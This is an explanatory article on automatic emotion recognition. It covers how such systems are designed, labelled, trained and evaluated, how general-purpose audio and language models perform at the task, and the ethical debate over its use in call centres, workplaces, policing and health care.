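# Ethical Risks of Automatic Emotion Recognition

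## How machines infer emotion

Automatic emotion recognition software infers a person's emotions from their face, voice, text or body signals. It usually returns a word, a number or both, such as "sad" or "anger 0.8". Vendors often sell it as "emotion AI". Researchers have worked on it for several decades, and companies now run it on phone calls, chat messages, product reviews and video.

*Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2021) lists the inputs that researchers have tried. Cameras record facial expressions, gestures and gait. Sensors on the body measure skin conductance, blood flow and breathing. Researchers have also used spoken and written language, including emoji. A phone call provides both the sound of the voice (pitch, loudness, pace and pauses) and the words, which speech-to-text software transcribes.

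Suppose a woman calls her broadband company about a bill she has already paid. The company records the call, and that afternoon a supervisor's screen shows "anger 0.8" beside her name. What that number can mean depends on earlier decisions by the system's developers. They chose a task, collected examples, had annotators (people paid or asked to do this work) label them with emotions, trained a model on the labels, and tested it on examples they had held back.

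### Choosing the task

"The caller's anger" can refer to three things. Felt emotion is what she feels. Conveyed emotion is what she tries to express, and she may be furious but keep her voice level because she wants a refund. Perceived emotion is what an observer thinks she feels. Research papers often claim to infer felt emotion, which Mohammad thinks is the framing people misuse most. He says machines can never infer someone's true emotional state, though he thinks they can sometimes infer a useful part of what people are trying to convey.

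People who read a message may label its emotions differently from the person who wrote it. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025) had 179 people play customers in written service chats and then label the emotions in their own first conversation. Three outside annotators labelled the same messages. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The annotators reached 0.61 with one another and 0.21 with the customers. Of the messages that either side marked as angry, both sides marked about 23%. The chats were role-played, so these figures may not apply to real customers.

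The designers also need a vocabulary of emotions, and psychology offers several.

Basic emotion theory holds that a few emotions, such as joy, sadness and fear, are universal and that each has its own typical expression. The psychologist Paul Ekman made the idea famous with work that began in the 1960s. Many psychologists now doubt or reject the theory's central claims.

A second approach uses continuous scales instead of categories. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal runs from calm to excited. Researchers often add dominance, the sense of being in control. Mild irritation and rage, for example, are then different points in the same space.

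According to appraisal theory, emotions arise from a person's evaluation of an event. Being charged twice by mistake may anger one customer and frighten another who cannot afford the second charge. A system built on this theory would need some information about the customer's situation as well as her voice.

In her theory of constructed emotion, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett proposed that the brain builds emotions from its experience of the world and signals from the body. On this theory, the signals that accompany anger can differ from person to person, which makes it hard to find a pattern in a recording that reliably indicates anger.

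Dataset builders mostly choose short lists of categories. *Emotion Analysis in NLP* (2024), a review of work on text, found that most datasets use Ekman's basic emotions and fewer use a rival list by Robert Plutchik. Speech research is similar. *Unrequited Emotions* (Wong, Talat and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 88 papers and found that anger, neutral, sadness and happiness each appeared in at least 65% of them, while valence appeared in 23% and frustration in 3%. Builders choose short lists largely for practical reasons. Models learn from examples that people have labelled, labels are hard to get in quantity, and a short list keeps the work manageable. Mohammad adds that a builder can use the word "anger" without believing in basic emotion theory, since people already use such words to talk about their feelings.

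### Collecting and labelling examples

Next the builders need recordings, and because companies rarely share their customer calls, researchers have relied on actors. In the survey by Wong and colleagues, 41% of the papers used IEMOCAP, the most popular speech dataset, which consists of actors performing scripted and improvised dialogues. Of the sixteen papers with a stated healthcare purpose, eleven tested their systems on speech that was almost entirely acted. If the broadband company's supplier also used acted speech, "anger 0.8" partly means that the caller sounds like an actor playing anger.

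The main alternative is speech that people produced for their own reasons. MSP-Podcast, probably the largest such collection, contains short clips from English podcasts. At least five crowdworkers judge each clip. According to *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025), each worker picks one main emotion from nine options: angry, sad, happy, surprised, fear, disgusted, contempt, neutral and "other". The workers also rate arousal, valence and dominance from 1 to 7, and the collection's creators average those ratings.

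Labelling emotion in speech is repetitive work. In *Investigating Affect Mining Techniques for Annotation Sample Selection* (2025), five hired listeners each had a month to rate 4,000 samples from a Finnish speech collection. They heard each sample at most twice, after four seconds of lead-in, and rated arousal and valence on separate sliders. They had to take a break of at least fifteen minutes after every half hour.

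Collections of natural speech are labelled with perceived emotion, because the speakers, such as people on a podcast, are not available to ask and listeners are easy to hire. Acted collections are labelled with the emotion that a director told the actor to express, which is a rather artificial kind of conveyed emotion. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) sorts 35 speech datasets by the source of their labels, with no category for felt emotion. Twenty-four have only the actor's intended emotion, nine have only listeners' perceptions, and two have both. The natural collections are much bigger, however, so about seven in ten of the recordings have only listeners' labels.

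Suppose five annotators hear a clip much like the broadband call, and four choose anger while one chooses neutral. The builders must then combine these judgments into a training label, a step known as label aggregation. They can use a majority vote, which labels the clip "anger" and discards the neutral judgment, or they can keep the proportions, anger 0.8 and neutral 0.2. The 0.8 means that four out of five strangers chose anger, not that the speaker was four-fifths angry or that the fifth listener was wrong.

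Some clips produce no clear majority among annotators. MSP-Podcast labels these "mixed", and researchers commonly discard them before training, as *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* (2026) did. A model trained only on the remaining clips is exposed to fewer ambiguous voices than it will encounter in a call centre.

### Training and testing

In training, software converts each clip into a long list of numbers and adjusts the model until its outputs fit the labels. At the last step the model gives every emotion on the list a raw score, s, and a standard formula turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

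p(anger) = exp(s for anger) ÷ the sum of exp(s) over every emotion on the list

The caller's 0.8 is a share of the total, so it depends on which other emotions are on the list. Suppose the model first assigns 0.56 to anger, 0.30 to frustration and 0.14 to neutral. Without "frustration" on the list, the same formula would spread its share over the other two, and anger would rise to 0.56 ÷ 0.70, or 0.8, even though the call was the same. This could plausibly happen to a woman complaining about a bill, since so few speech papers include frustration.

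The meaning of a 0.8 score for anger also depends on the label format. If the builders trained on majority labels, 0.8 estimates the chance that most annotators would call the clip angry. Bellver-Soler, Martín-Fernández and colleagues (2026), in *Audio System One Model*, trained on the votes themselves, so a 0.8 from their system predicts that 80% of listeners would choose anger. Neither score measures how strong the anger is, which would take a different task and different labels. Both are trustworthy only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that when it outputs 0.8 for a large batch of clips, the predicted outcome occurs about 80% of the time.

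Training clips last seconds and the call lasted minutes, so the system scores each stretch of speech, and the vendor must also choose how to combine those scores for the supervisor's screen. A score of 0.8 would mean sustained anger if it is an average, but it might come from one loud sentence if it is a peak.

Developers test the model on clips held out from training, preferably from new speakers, and compare its outputs with the annotators' labels. An advertised accuracy of 85% therefore means that the system matched the annotators on 85% of the test clips. It does not measure how often the system correctly identified what speakers felt, or how likely it is to be right about a particular caller.

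Emotion recognition systems get modest scores on natural speech. The best systems that Bellver-Soler and colleagues compared reached a macro-F1 of about 0.40 on podcast clips with eight possible emotions. (Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1, penalises both misses and false alarms, and gives rare emotions the same weight as common ones.) Acted speech is easier to classify. When Zhang and colleagues trained one model on each of their datasets in turn, it averaged 66 out of 100 on the acted datasets and 40 on the natural ones.

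### General-purpose models

In 2026 the broadband company can skip all of these steps by giving a general language model the transcript, or an audio model the recording, and asking what the caller is feeling. These models can answer without a dedicated emotion classifier because they were trained on enormous collections of text and sound in which people often describe and display emotion. Researchers call this zero-shot use.

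In a typical set of instructions, Zhang and colleagues tell the model to act as an emotion recognition system, list the permitted labels, and ask for a probability for each, adding up to 1. In some versions, they first ask for a transcript or a description of pitch, loudness and pauses. The model generates the resulting "anger 0.8" as text. No one has fitted it to listeners' votes, although it looks identical on the supervisor's screen to a score that has been fitted.

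The two open models in that study scored below conventionally trained systems on all 30 datasets that allowed a comparison. One model's score varied by more than 20 points on 11 of the 35 datasets, depending on which of five versions of the instructions it received. Bellver-Soler and colleagues tested six audio models and took the probabilities directly from the models' internal output instead of asking the models to write them. The best model reached a macro-F1 of 0.31, compared with 0.38 for their own small trained system. The probabilities were worse than the labels. For all six models, they fitted the listeners' votes less well than a single fixed answer used for every clip.

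Much of the trouble is that these models infer emotion from the words. One of the six kept 84% of its score when it received only the transcript. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested tone separately, using recordings of bland sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" spoken in different emotional tones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked up something from tone, but not much, naming the right emotion 35% of the time from the audio, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

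The most recent study is also the closest to the broadband call. In *Does the Voice Matter?*, Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026) took 30 real calls between eye patients and an automated clinical phone agent, and asked five general-purpose models whether each patient utterance sounded frustrated. About 59% of patients' utterances on such calls are one or two words long. In two of the calls, patients gave the same answer, "Some of the time", but annotators heard frustration in only one, a difference that a transcript cannot show.

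The models also did poorly on one-word answers in general. Human annotators had marked 39 of these as frustrated, and each model identified three or four of them from transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 23 when it received the audio and an instruction to attend to the delivery, but it also wrongly flagged 77 of the 278 one-word answers that were not frustrated. With a neutral instruction, it identified 4. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash identified only 4 even with the instruction about delivery, so a company cannot assume that a newer model will do better. The numbers are small, and a single annotator labelled 24 of the calls. Still, most of these systems will probably give a low anger score to a customer who answers "Fine" through gritted teeth, and may give a high one to a customer who says "I'm furious" in a cheerful voice.

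### Where people meet it now

- Call centres, where software analyses recorded or live calls.
- Voice assistants and chatbots that adapt their replies to the user's apparent mood.
- Health care, including tools that help patients and clinicians track mood over time. Frustration detection for automated patient calls is still under test.
- Market research, where companies film volunteers' faces as they watch advertisements and run sentiment analysis on reviews and posts.
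- Cars, where cameras monitor drivers for signs of inattention.
- Social media, where governments and health agencies track public feeling about policies and, more controversially, about themselves.

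## The main views on whether to use it

People disagree about whether a broadband company should use software to score its callers' emotions. Some critics would say no, because supervisors can learn very little from the score about how a caller feels. Others would object more if the score were accurate. Many researchers would first want to know what supervisors plan to do with it. Developers would reply that a company can help an upset customer if it notices that she is upset. Some people hold more than one of these views.

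### The inference is unsound

Kate Crawford, who studies AI's effects on society and wrote *Atlas of AI*, presented the scientific objection in *Time* magazine in 2021. During the pandemic, companies had begun pitching software that watches remote workers and schoolchildren through their cameras and sorts their facial expressions into six supposedly universal emotions. Crawford cited a 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other scientists, who concluded that a smile is not enough to show that someone is happy, nor a scowl that someone is angry.

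One view is that governments should keep emotion recognition out of decisions in which people can lose a job or come under suspicion, because nobody should make such decisions with an unproven instrument. Its supporters argue that a company selling emotion recognition is claiming that outward signs reveal inner states well enough to act on, and that the best research does not support this claim. Employers, schools and police nevertheless use the output to judge people.

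Crawford wants AI systems that directly affect people's lives to be tested as thoroughly as many countries require for drugs and vaccines. Sellers would then have to show that each product works for the purpose it is sold for, instead of critics having to show that every product fails. As a warning, she cites a review of 232 algorithms for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its course, which found none of them fit for clinical use. Those algorithms had nothing to do with emotion, but the result suggests that developers can produce many tools that fail a proper check, even in medicine.

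In 2019 the AI Now Institute, a research group that Crawford co-founded, also called for legislation on what it terms "affect recognition" (Sophos News, 2019).

ARTICLE 19, a human rights organisation that campaigns for freedom of expression, wants a ban on designing, developing, selling and using emotion recognition, including products that pass trials. Its *Emotional Entanglement* (2021), a study of the Chinese market, lists three assumptions behind the products: that facial expressions are universal, that they reveal emotional states, and that the resulting inferences are reliable enough for making decisions. According to the report, scientists have been discrediting all three for decades. Chinese police nevertheless use the software to pick out "suspicious" people, schools use it to monitor attention, and some companies use it to decide who gets credit.

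The organisation gives two responses to the argument that the technology will improve. It says that the technology's foundations are pseudoscientific and racist, and that using it to monitor and control people violates their rights in any case. Only the second response could justify a permanent ban, since later products could stop relying on those foundations. In policing, for example, a camera can record the face of a suspect who refuses to speak. The report says some Chinese companies hinted to police that their software could help officers get around suspects' protection against self-incrimination.

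Critics often compare the technology to physiognomy, which ARTICLE 19 defines as the pseudoscientific practice of inferring character from appearance, especially the face. Luke Stark and Jevan Hutson, in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence* (2022), argue that software revives this practice when it infers people's character or abilities from their bodies and behaviour, and they ask lawmakers to stop it. A program that only outputs "sad" is not quite physiognomy, because a passing feeling is not a character trait. It comes much closer when the buyer treats the feeling as a sign of something lasting, for instance when an employer rejects a nervous applicant as unreliable.

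After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US authorities set up an airport screening programme called SPOT to find terrorists by their signs of stress, fear or deception. Futurism reported, in an article on Crawford's criticism, that the programme cost $900 million and that there is no evidence it ever worked. SPOT relied on trained officers to watch for these signs, so its failure is stronger evidence against the idea of reading danger in a face than against any particular software.

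The word "pseudoscience" may be too strong. The 2019 review was about faces, and software can also use words, which people often use to tell others how they feel. The dispute over faces is also narrower than it sounds. According to Scientific American, both sides accept that facial movements vary for a given emotion, but they disagree about whether the movements are uniform enough to show what someone is feeling. A careful vendor could also claim only that its software predicts what most listeners would hear in a voice, which is testable and sometimes true. But a supervisor who sees "anger 0.8" beside a customer's name will probably not read it as a prediction of what listeners would hear.

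### Accurate inference can still wrong a person

If bad science were the whole problem, better science would solve it. A second group of critics thinks that it would not.

*Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023) recommends refusing the technology because neither technical fixes nor new policies could remove many of its harms. The researchers interviewed 15 American workers, six of whom knew that their employers used emotion AI on them. They asked the other nine to imagine that the monitoring they were already under, such as security cameras, could also detect their feelings. Participants saw this as a deep violation of privacy. The researchers argued that the law should recognise an individual right to "emotional privacy", a term they introduced. Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues also concluded that some harms at work would persist even if developers dealt with inaccuracy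 and bias.

The fifteen interviews show that people can object to an employer having the information at all, in addition to fearing that it will be wrong. But they are too few to show how common these attitudes are, and most participants were imagining the system.

Developers often reply that their products do not identify anyone. In *Emotional AI, soft biometrics and the surveillance of emotional life* (2020), the media scholar Andrew McStay asked whether such products raise privacy concerns even if this is true. He found a weak consensus among companies, regulators and campaigners that they do, although for different reasons.

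The philosopher Alexandra Prégent gives the most detailed version of the argument. In *Technosocial risks of ‘ideal’ emotion recognition technologies* (2026), she imagines a system that combines signals from the face, voice, behaviour and body, adjusts for individuals and cultures, and reliably infers what people feel in real time. No such system exists, but imagining one lets her set aside error and bias and see whether any objection remains.

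Her answer depends on what emotional expressions are for. People show their feelings involuntarily, but they also use expressions to do things, such as apologise. Suppose a man apologises to his sister while he is still irritated with her. He lowers his gaze and softens his voice, and he sincerely accepts that he was wrong and intends to behave better. His sister would normally judge his sincerity by whether he does behave better. If she wore glasses that displayed "irritation" while he spoke, the apology might well fail, even though he was sincere and the glasses had identified his irritation correctly.

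Prégent finds the same pattern in a parent who hides fear to calm a child, and in a teacher who hides frustration so as not to discourage a struggling pupil. Her reasoning has four steps:

1. People need acts such as apology, reassurance and tact in order to repair relationships, care for one another and work together.
2. These acts succeed only if other people cannot look straight past them to the feeling of the moment.
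3. An accurate and trusted system lets other people do exactly that.
4. So the system undermines these acts, and greater accuracy does not cure the harm and may make it worse.

She concludes that accuracy does not by itself make the technology legitimate, and that in some settings it is a reason to restrict it.

In her doctoral thesis, *Emotional privacy*, Prégent (2026) treats emotional privacy as a moral right. A person has emotional privacy as long as she can manage how readable her feelings are to others, and someone who defeats that ability violates her right. Blushing or having an unusually perceptive friend does not violate the right, because she can still manage most of what other people see. The right is "pro tanto", meaning it always carries weight but other considerations can outweigh it.

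The thesis tests this right on three invented cases, each with a perfectly accurate system.

- Alfred wears glasses and a watch that track his stress. At dinner with friends, they detect his desire for a friend's spouse. His phone lights up with "arousal spike (87%)", and two other guests see it.
- Marie, a senior surgeon in the middle of a custody dispute, arrives at work glad to think about something else. The hospital's monitor announces "Not emotionally ready to proceed", locks her out of signing orders and books her a well-being debrief, while her colleagues look on.
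- A minister apologises on television after a teenager's killing. Viewers check her with an app, which shows "remorse (10%)", and commentators discuss the score instead of her reasons.

Alfred has done nothing wrong and chose the device himself, but he loses the chance to deal with an unwelcome feeling before other people find out about it. The minister's apology was supposed to acknowledge a death and calm an angry public, and it could have done both whatever she felt at the time.

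Marie's case is the hardest because her patients also have a stake in it. They need her to operate well, and her record and her conduct that morning are better evidence of whether she will than her feelings about a custody dispute. A hospital could argue that it would be reckless to ignore a sign that a surgeon is unfit to operate, but many people do careful work on bad days. The hospital's argument would be much stronger if emotional distress did predict surgical errors, and Prégent could accept that, since the right is pro tanto, meaning it can be outweighed.

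The main objection comes from the philosopher Jesper Ryberg, who wrote about security cameras and later about technology that reads brain activity. He pointed out that nobody thinks people violate anyone's privacy by watching the street from their windows, and asked why it should matter if a camera does the watching. Applied to emotion recognition, the objection is that people read one another's faces all day, so a machine that does the same thing more efficiently introduces no new wrong. Annabelle Lever and Benjamin Goold replied that state cameras come with coercive power and stored records. Ryberg answered that this did not explain how the cameras violate privacy.

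For Prégent, the two kinds of reading differ in how they work. A friend's reading is a guess, which the friend can revise when the other person says "I'm just tired". A machine's reading is systematic and one-sided, and the person being read cannot negotiate over it. Prégent admits that technology may reach this point through small improvements, and compares this to the shift from mobile phones to smartphones. Each step looked like a better phone, but the result was a different kind of thing, and nobody can say exactly when that happened.

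The reply is persuasive about the imagined system, but Prégent defines that system as one that has already crossed the line. Whether the broadband company's software has crossed it is a separate question. The harm in her cases also seems to come more from people trusting the system than from its accuracy. Marie's colleagues would doubt her just as much if the monitor were wrong, as long as they believed it. This part of the harm could therefore occur well before accurate systems exist. If the monitor were accurate, Marie would also lose the ability to defend herself by saying that it had made a mistake.

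Prégent also considers whether people would simply adapt, as they have to other losses of privacy. She thinks they would develop new customs, but that these would not replace what was lost. If others accept an apology only when a device confirms guilt, nobody can commit to making amends before they feel guilty. This is plausible for apologies between friends, but seems less so for a call to a broadband company, where neither side expects much emotional openness and the caller mostly wants a refund.

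She accepts, however, that knowing what people feel might sometimes expose malice or manipulation, and that closer scrutiny may be justified in narrow, high-stakes settings that already have their own rules of evidence and accountability. Elsewhere, she would keep inferred emotions out of performance reviews, disciplinary procedures and judgements of sincerity. Bouchagiar, whose proposals PYMNTS summarised, would place stricter limits on the state. He would ban police from using AI to monitor emotions, and would recognise a human right to "opacity" that protects people's inner lives however capable the technology becomes.

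### One name for many tasks

Mohammad opens his ethics sheet by asking whether anyone should build these systems, and declines to answer yes or no because "emotion recognition" can mean so many things. He lists nine kinds of task, several of which do not involve working out what a particular living person feels. For example, a literary scholar can trace a character's emotions through a novel, and a linguist can study how people express gratitude. Other tasks include inferring a speaker's attitude to a policy or the feelings that a post stirs up in its readers. Mohammad expects many people to accept research on gratitude but to find it inappropriate for an insurer to set premiums by inferred emotion, though both count as emotion recognition.

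One view is that each use should be judged separately, because whether it is acceptable to infer someone's feelings depends on how the result will be used, who benefits, and what happens to the person whose feelings are inferred if the result is wrong. All of these can differ between customers using the same software. On this view, a single verdict on the whole technology will either permit some harmful uses or forbid some harmless ones.

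The broadband company could use "anger 0.8" in several ways:

- It could average the scores from ten thousand calls to find out which of its letters confuse people. Random errors would largely cancel out, although a consistent bias would not, and nobody would act on one caller's score.
- It could send angry callers to its most experienced staff, in which case a mistake costs someone a slightly longer wait.
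- It could cut an employee's bonus when her callers sound angry, and so punish her for bills that she did not send.
- It could sell the scores to a lender.

Only the last two seem clearly wrong, and they would be wrong even with a very good model. Luke Stark and Jesse Hoey argue in *The Ethics of Emotion in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) that a system's social effects also depend on the choice of theory and data behind it. They warn against taking computer scientists' theories of emotion as the truth about what people feel.

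Mohammad justifies permitting some uses by comparing emotion recognition to machine translation and web search, which are often useful even though the machine does not understand what the user wants. He argues that machines need at least a limited ability to recognise emotion if they are to interact with people respectfully, and that they will therefore cause some harm. He thinks that emotions are much more personal than search queries and that a machine affects people at a scale individuals rarely reach, so he wants designers to meet high standards, use the systems to assist human decisions, and protect people who have little power.

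Case-by-case judgement gives a lot of discretion to whoever decides. A company that buys emotion recognition software to route calls can also use it to grade its staff. ARTICLE 19 lists this shift in purpose, known as function creep, among its concerns, and it wants campaigners to act before the technology spreads. A general ban is cruder than case-by-case judgement but far easier to enforce.

Deciding what a ban should cover can be hard too. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Workplace surveillance tools* (2026) collects the arguments over a bill that would stop employers from using surveillance tools to infer workers' emotional states. A coalition of business groups objected that a blanket ban would affect legitimate tools, including those that detect shouting or calls for help, spot unsafe driving, or flag inappropriate behaviour towards customers.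 Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that supports the bill, expected such examples and argued that employers could do all of this just as well by other means.

Both sides have a point. A microphone that raises an alarm at a scream can work from loudness and a few words, without inferring fear. A carefully written ban on inferring emotion need not cover a microphone that works this way. Tools that flag "inappropriate behaviour" are harder to exempt, because some would do it by listening for hostility in the employee's voice.

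### The benefits justify use with safeguards

Rosalind Picard, the engineer who named the field of affective computing in 1997, thought that computers that ignored emotion were missing something important. In a passage that Prégent quotes, she wrote that designers could keep building such machines, which "make decisions according to brittle rules and laws", or take the risk of building machines that recognise and communicate emotions. She later co-founded Affectiva, which became one of the best-known emotion recognition companies.

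Later researchers give practical reasons for using emotion recognition. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking the Emotional World of Visual Media*, observe that home assistants carry out commands but cannot respond to how the user feels, and they expect this to limit robots that work closely with people. Latif, Ali and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Based Emotion Recognition*, list benefits in several fields. In health care, software could help people understand their own moods and help clinicians follow the emotional effects of an illness. In cars, it could monitor fatigue, stress and attention. In schools, it could help teachers notice when pupils lose interest. Other developers have proposed communication aids, including some for autistic people, and chatbots that notice distress.

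The strongest argument for using emotion recognition is that distress, exhaustion and rage do serious harm, often when no other person is there to notice. Software can watch continuously and cheaply, and it does not have to be right every time, because a false alarm does little harm when the response is gentle. Designers can limit the remaining risks through consent, security and human oversight. On this view, refusing the technology altogether would mean accepting preventable harm.

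Errors in emotion recognition may do less harm when the software's response is gentle. In the study of patient phone calls by Michael and colleagues, one model flagged 100 one-word answers as frustrated and was right about 23 of them. That error rate would be unacceptable if the labels were entered in medical records. But if the phone agent only asks, "Would you like to speak to a nurse?", 77 patients get an offer they did not need, and 23 frustrated patients get one they might welcome. Another 16 frustrated answers go unnoticed, as they would have without the software. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how busy the nurses are and how irritating patients find the question.

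Evidence that emotion recognition leaves people better off is much thinner than the list of promised benefits. For someone to benefit, the software must detect a state, someone must respond, and the response must help. Latif and colleagues cite studies in which anger made drivers perform worse, but those studies do not show that detecting anger prevents crashes. To show that, researchers would have to compare accidents or near misses among similar drivers with and without the system. They would also need to separate emotion from fatigue, because a camera that sounds an alarm when a driver's eyes close may save lives without inferring any emotion.

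Therapy chatbots have better evidence behind them, though it covers more than emotion recognition. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, either to use a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks or to wait. Depression scores fell by an average of about 6.1 points in the chatbot group and 2.6 points in the waiting group. A chatbot presumably has to pick up on distress in what people write to reply well, but the trial compared the whole chatbot with no chatbot, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from recognising emotion. The trial also did not test sending people's emotion scores to an employer or an insurer, the sort of use privacy critics object to most.

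Workers often doubt that emotion recognition on the job would benefit them. The University of Michigan School of Information describes a survey in which a third of workers saw no benefit to themselves in hypothetical uses of emotion AI. Those who did see some benefit also had serious concerns, such as losing privacy and autonomy. Vendors promise better performance and well-being, but workers expected anxiety and distraction that would make their work worse. These reactions to scenarios don't measure the effects of a real system, but they are a reason not to assume that what benefits the employer also benefits the employee.

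People also disagree about what counts as a benefit. Latif and colleagues list helping to "influence the mood of the overall population" among the technology's promises, and a few pages later they list manipulation among its perils. A health agency calming people in an emergency and a government dampening a protest might both describe their work as influencing the public's mood, and it would be difficult to write a safeguard that permits one and stops the other.

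### Common ground

No one on any side thinks a current system can read a person's whole inner state. Mohammad rules it out for future systems too. Prégent accepts that current systems are limited and treats a perfect one as a thought experiment. Latif and colleagues, who are among the optimists, acknowledge that most training labels may not reflect what the person felt. Wang and colleagues describe automated understanding of emotion in images and video as still at an early stage. Marketing claims go further than the research. Prégent's thesis quotes from the launch of Kopernica, a product whose makers said it could interpret a broad range of emotional and cognitive states "with scientific precision".

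There is also some agreement about the worst uses. ARTICLE 19 quotes Picard saying that uses in places like China worried her so deeply that she was holding back from some of her own work and asking colleagues to think about safeguards. According to Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings*, Paul Ekman, whose research inspired many early products, now considers the technology a serious threat to privacy and wants it heavily regulated. Mohammad singles out military, intelligence and educational uses as especially controversial.

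Some critics accept particular uses as well. In an interview on the AI Now Institute's website, Shazeda Ahmed, who co-wrote the ARTICLE 19 report, called software that checks drivers' faces for distress one of the benign applications she had found. The ban her report proposes would presumably cover that software too. European lawmakers allowed for such cases by including medical and safety exceptions in their ban on emotion AI in workplaces, Tech Brew notes.

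### Where they part

The remaining disagreements concern both facts and values, and most of them involve some of each.

- **Can guidance make the technology acceptable?** Mohammad hopes that developers who think through the consequences before they build will make better choices. Roemmich and colleagues doubt that better design can remove many of the harms, and would rather that employers did without it.
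- **Do outward signs show what a person feels?** This is mainly a factual question, and Crawford's argument depends on it. *Labels and Emotions* treats confidence in the underlying science as a necessary condition for judging how anyone should use these systems. Prégent disagrees about where the main danger lies. One of the propositions that accompany her thesis is that the ethical risks come primarily from potential future accuracy.
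- **Can developers remove bias from the data?** If they can, one objection to careful use becomes weaker. If the labels themselves depend on whose judgement counts as correct, collecting more of them may not help.
- **Can it serve people who express emotion differently?** A tool that helps one autistic person to communicate might misread another in a job interview, so an average benefit may hide who is paying for it.
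- **Does scoring change how people behave?** Prégent predicts that people will lose room to manage their own expressions. Researchers can check part of this by studying workers whose employers already monitor them, but they would still have to decide how much adjustment an employer may fairly demand.
- **Can consent and data protection limit surveillance?** Those who favour safeguards need a consent that people can really refuse. Workers, pupils and suspects often cannot refuse.
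- **Does knowing someone's feelings give power over them?** The factual part is whether inferred emotions make persuasion more effective. The moral part is where helping someone to manage a feeling turns into exploiting it.
- **What should the law assume when the evidence is incomplete?** Crawford would make sellers prove their products first, and ARTICLE 19 would not let them sell at all. The business groups in California would permit the tools and regulate how employers use them.

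## Ethics sheets and other guidance for developers

Saif Mohammad, who studies emotion in language at Canada's National Research Council, proposed ethics sheets in *Ethics Sheets for AI Tasks* (2021). These documents are meant to make developers consider the ethics of a system before they build it. He then wrote one for emotion recognition. Other researchers and an engineering association have also produced guidance, and a few companies have set limits on what they will sell.

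### Documenting a task before anyone builds

Like a survey article, an ethics sheet gathers existing work for other people to use. It deals with the ethics of one AI task, meaning anything that people might want to automate with AI, such as translating text or recognising emotion. The sheet covers the assumptions behind the usual way of framing the task, the choices developers face, the drawbacks of each choice for different people, and known ways to reduce harm.

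Developers already had datasheets and model cards. A datasheet describes the contents and intended uses of one dataset. A model card describes the intended uses of one trained model and how well it performs in different conditions. If the broadband company's supplier wrote both, the datasheet could disclose that the voices in the training data belonged to actors, and the model card could give separate accuracy figures for callers with different accents. But the supplier would write them after making the software, when it would have little reason to ask whether anyone should score callers' anger at all.

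Besides timing, Mohammad objects that people who document their own dataset or model want others to adopt it, so they have an incentive to make it look good, and they can easily fall back on standard phrases. A thorough ethical analysis also takes a lot of reading, which a new researcher with a few months to build something and publish is unlikely to do. One author can do that reading for a whole task, and many teams can use the result.

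One of his examples is software that infers personality from what someone says. Before designing anything, a team can ask three questions that matter for every system of this kind, however well made: whether the science is good enough to attempt this, which theory of personality to rely on, and how people might misuse the results.

Mohammad would rather have several competing ethics sheets for each task than a single official one. He expects small teams to miss important perspectives, and large committees to leave out controversial ideas that threaten people in power. He wants authors to revise their sheets as technology and values change.

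### The fifty considerations

The sheet on emotion recognition appeared in a journal in June 2022, according to Mohammad's poster about it. After short sections on inputs, tasks and applications, it lists fifty considerations in five categories. Four follow the stages of development, and the fifth covers privacy and social groups at every stage.

Ten considerations concern task design. Mohammad observes that buyers often have one emotion task in mind and wrongly assume that an off-the-shelf system performs it. For example, software that measures how emotional the wording is can do well on reviews of vacuum cleaners but has trouble with film reviews, where it must tell a sad plot from a disappointed viewer. Developers should also decide whether they need predictions about individuals or only about large groups. A system usually has little information about any one person and relies on what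 is typical of others, so it tends to serve unusual people badly. Mohammad also asks who benefits from the automation, whether it shifts power towards people who have little of it, and how it will treat neurodivergent users.

The thirteen considerations on data include several about the people who produced it. Reading suicidal or abusive messages can harm annotators, so Mohammad recommends warning them, limiting what each one sees and offering psychological help where needed. A small share of users write a large share of social media posts, so dataset builders should cap the number they take from each person. Mohammad and his colleagues kept at most three tweets per person in a dataset about loneliness. He also warns that aggregating labels by majority vote can erase minority views, and that a system that recognises only some expressions of emotion implies that the others are abnormal.

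The eight considerations on method include spurious correlations, which are patterns that help a model on its training data but have little to do with the task. One system that answered questions about pictures tended to say "snow" whenever someone asked what covered the ground, because its training data contained that question only for snowy scenes. An emotion model can similarly learn to associate a nationality with negative feelings. Mohammad also discusses context, which improves predictions but reduces privacy. If the broadband company knew how a caller usually talks, its software could better tell whether she was angry or just loud, but the company would have to keep a record of her voice. The group also covers the line between managing a user's emotions and manipulating them.

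Ten of the considerations in Mohammad's ethics sheet cover impact and evaluation. He tells developers to expect some harm even when a system works correctly, and to give people a way to report it. He also wants people to be able to contest a prediction, and cites an argument by Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli that this matters more than explaining how the system works. One tool he suggests would take a person's case and find the most similar example that the system labels differently. A caller marked as angry might learn that the system would have labeled a slightly quieter version of her complaint neutral, which would give her something specific to object to.

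The last nine concern privacy and social groups, including group privacy. Mohammad recommends reporting results separately for each group because an average can hide a serious failure. If a model correctly classifies 90% of 900 clips from native speakers but only 50% of 100 clips from people speaking a second language, its overall accuracy is 86%. To calculate accuracy for each group, the developer needs to know which speakers belong to it. Asking them may intrude on their privacy, and guessing from names or speech may put people in the wrong group. Mohammad sometimes prefers to test a more directly relevant trait, such as skin tone instead of race in face recognition.

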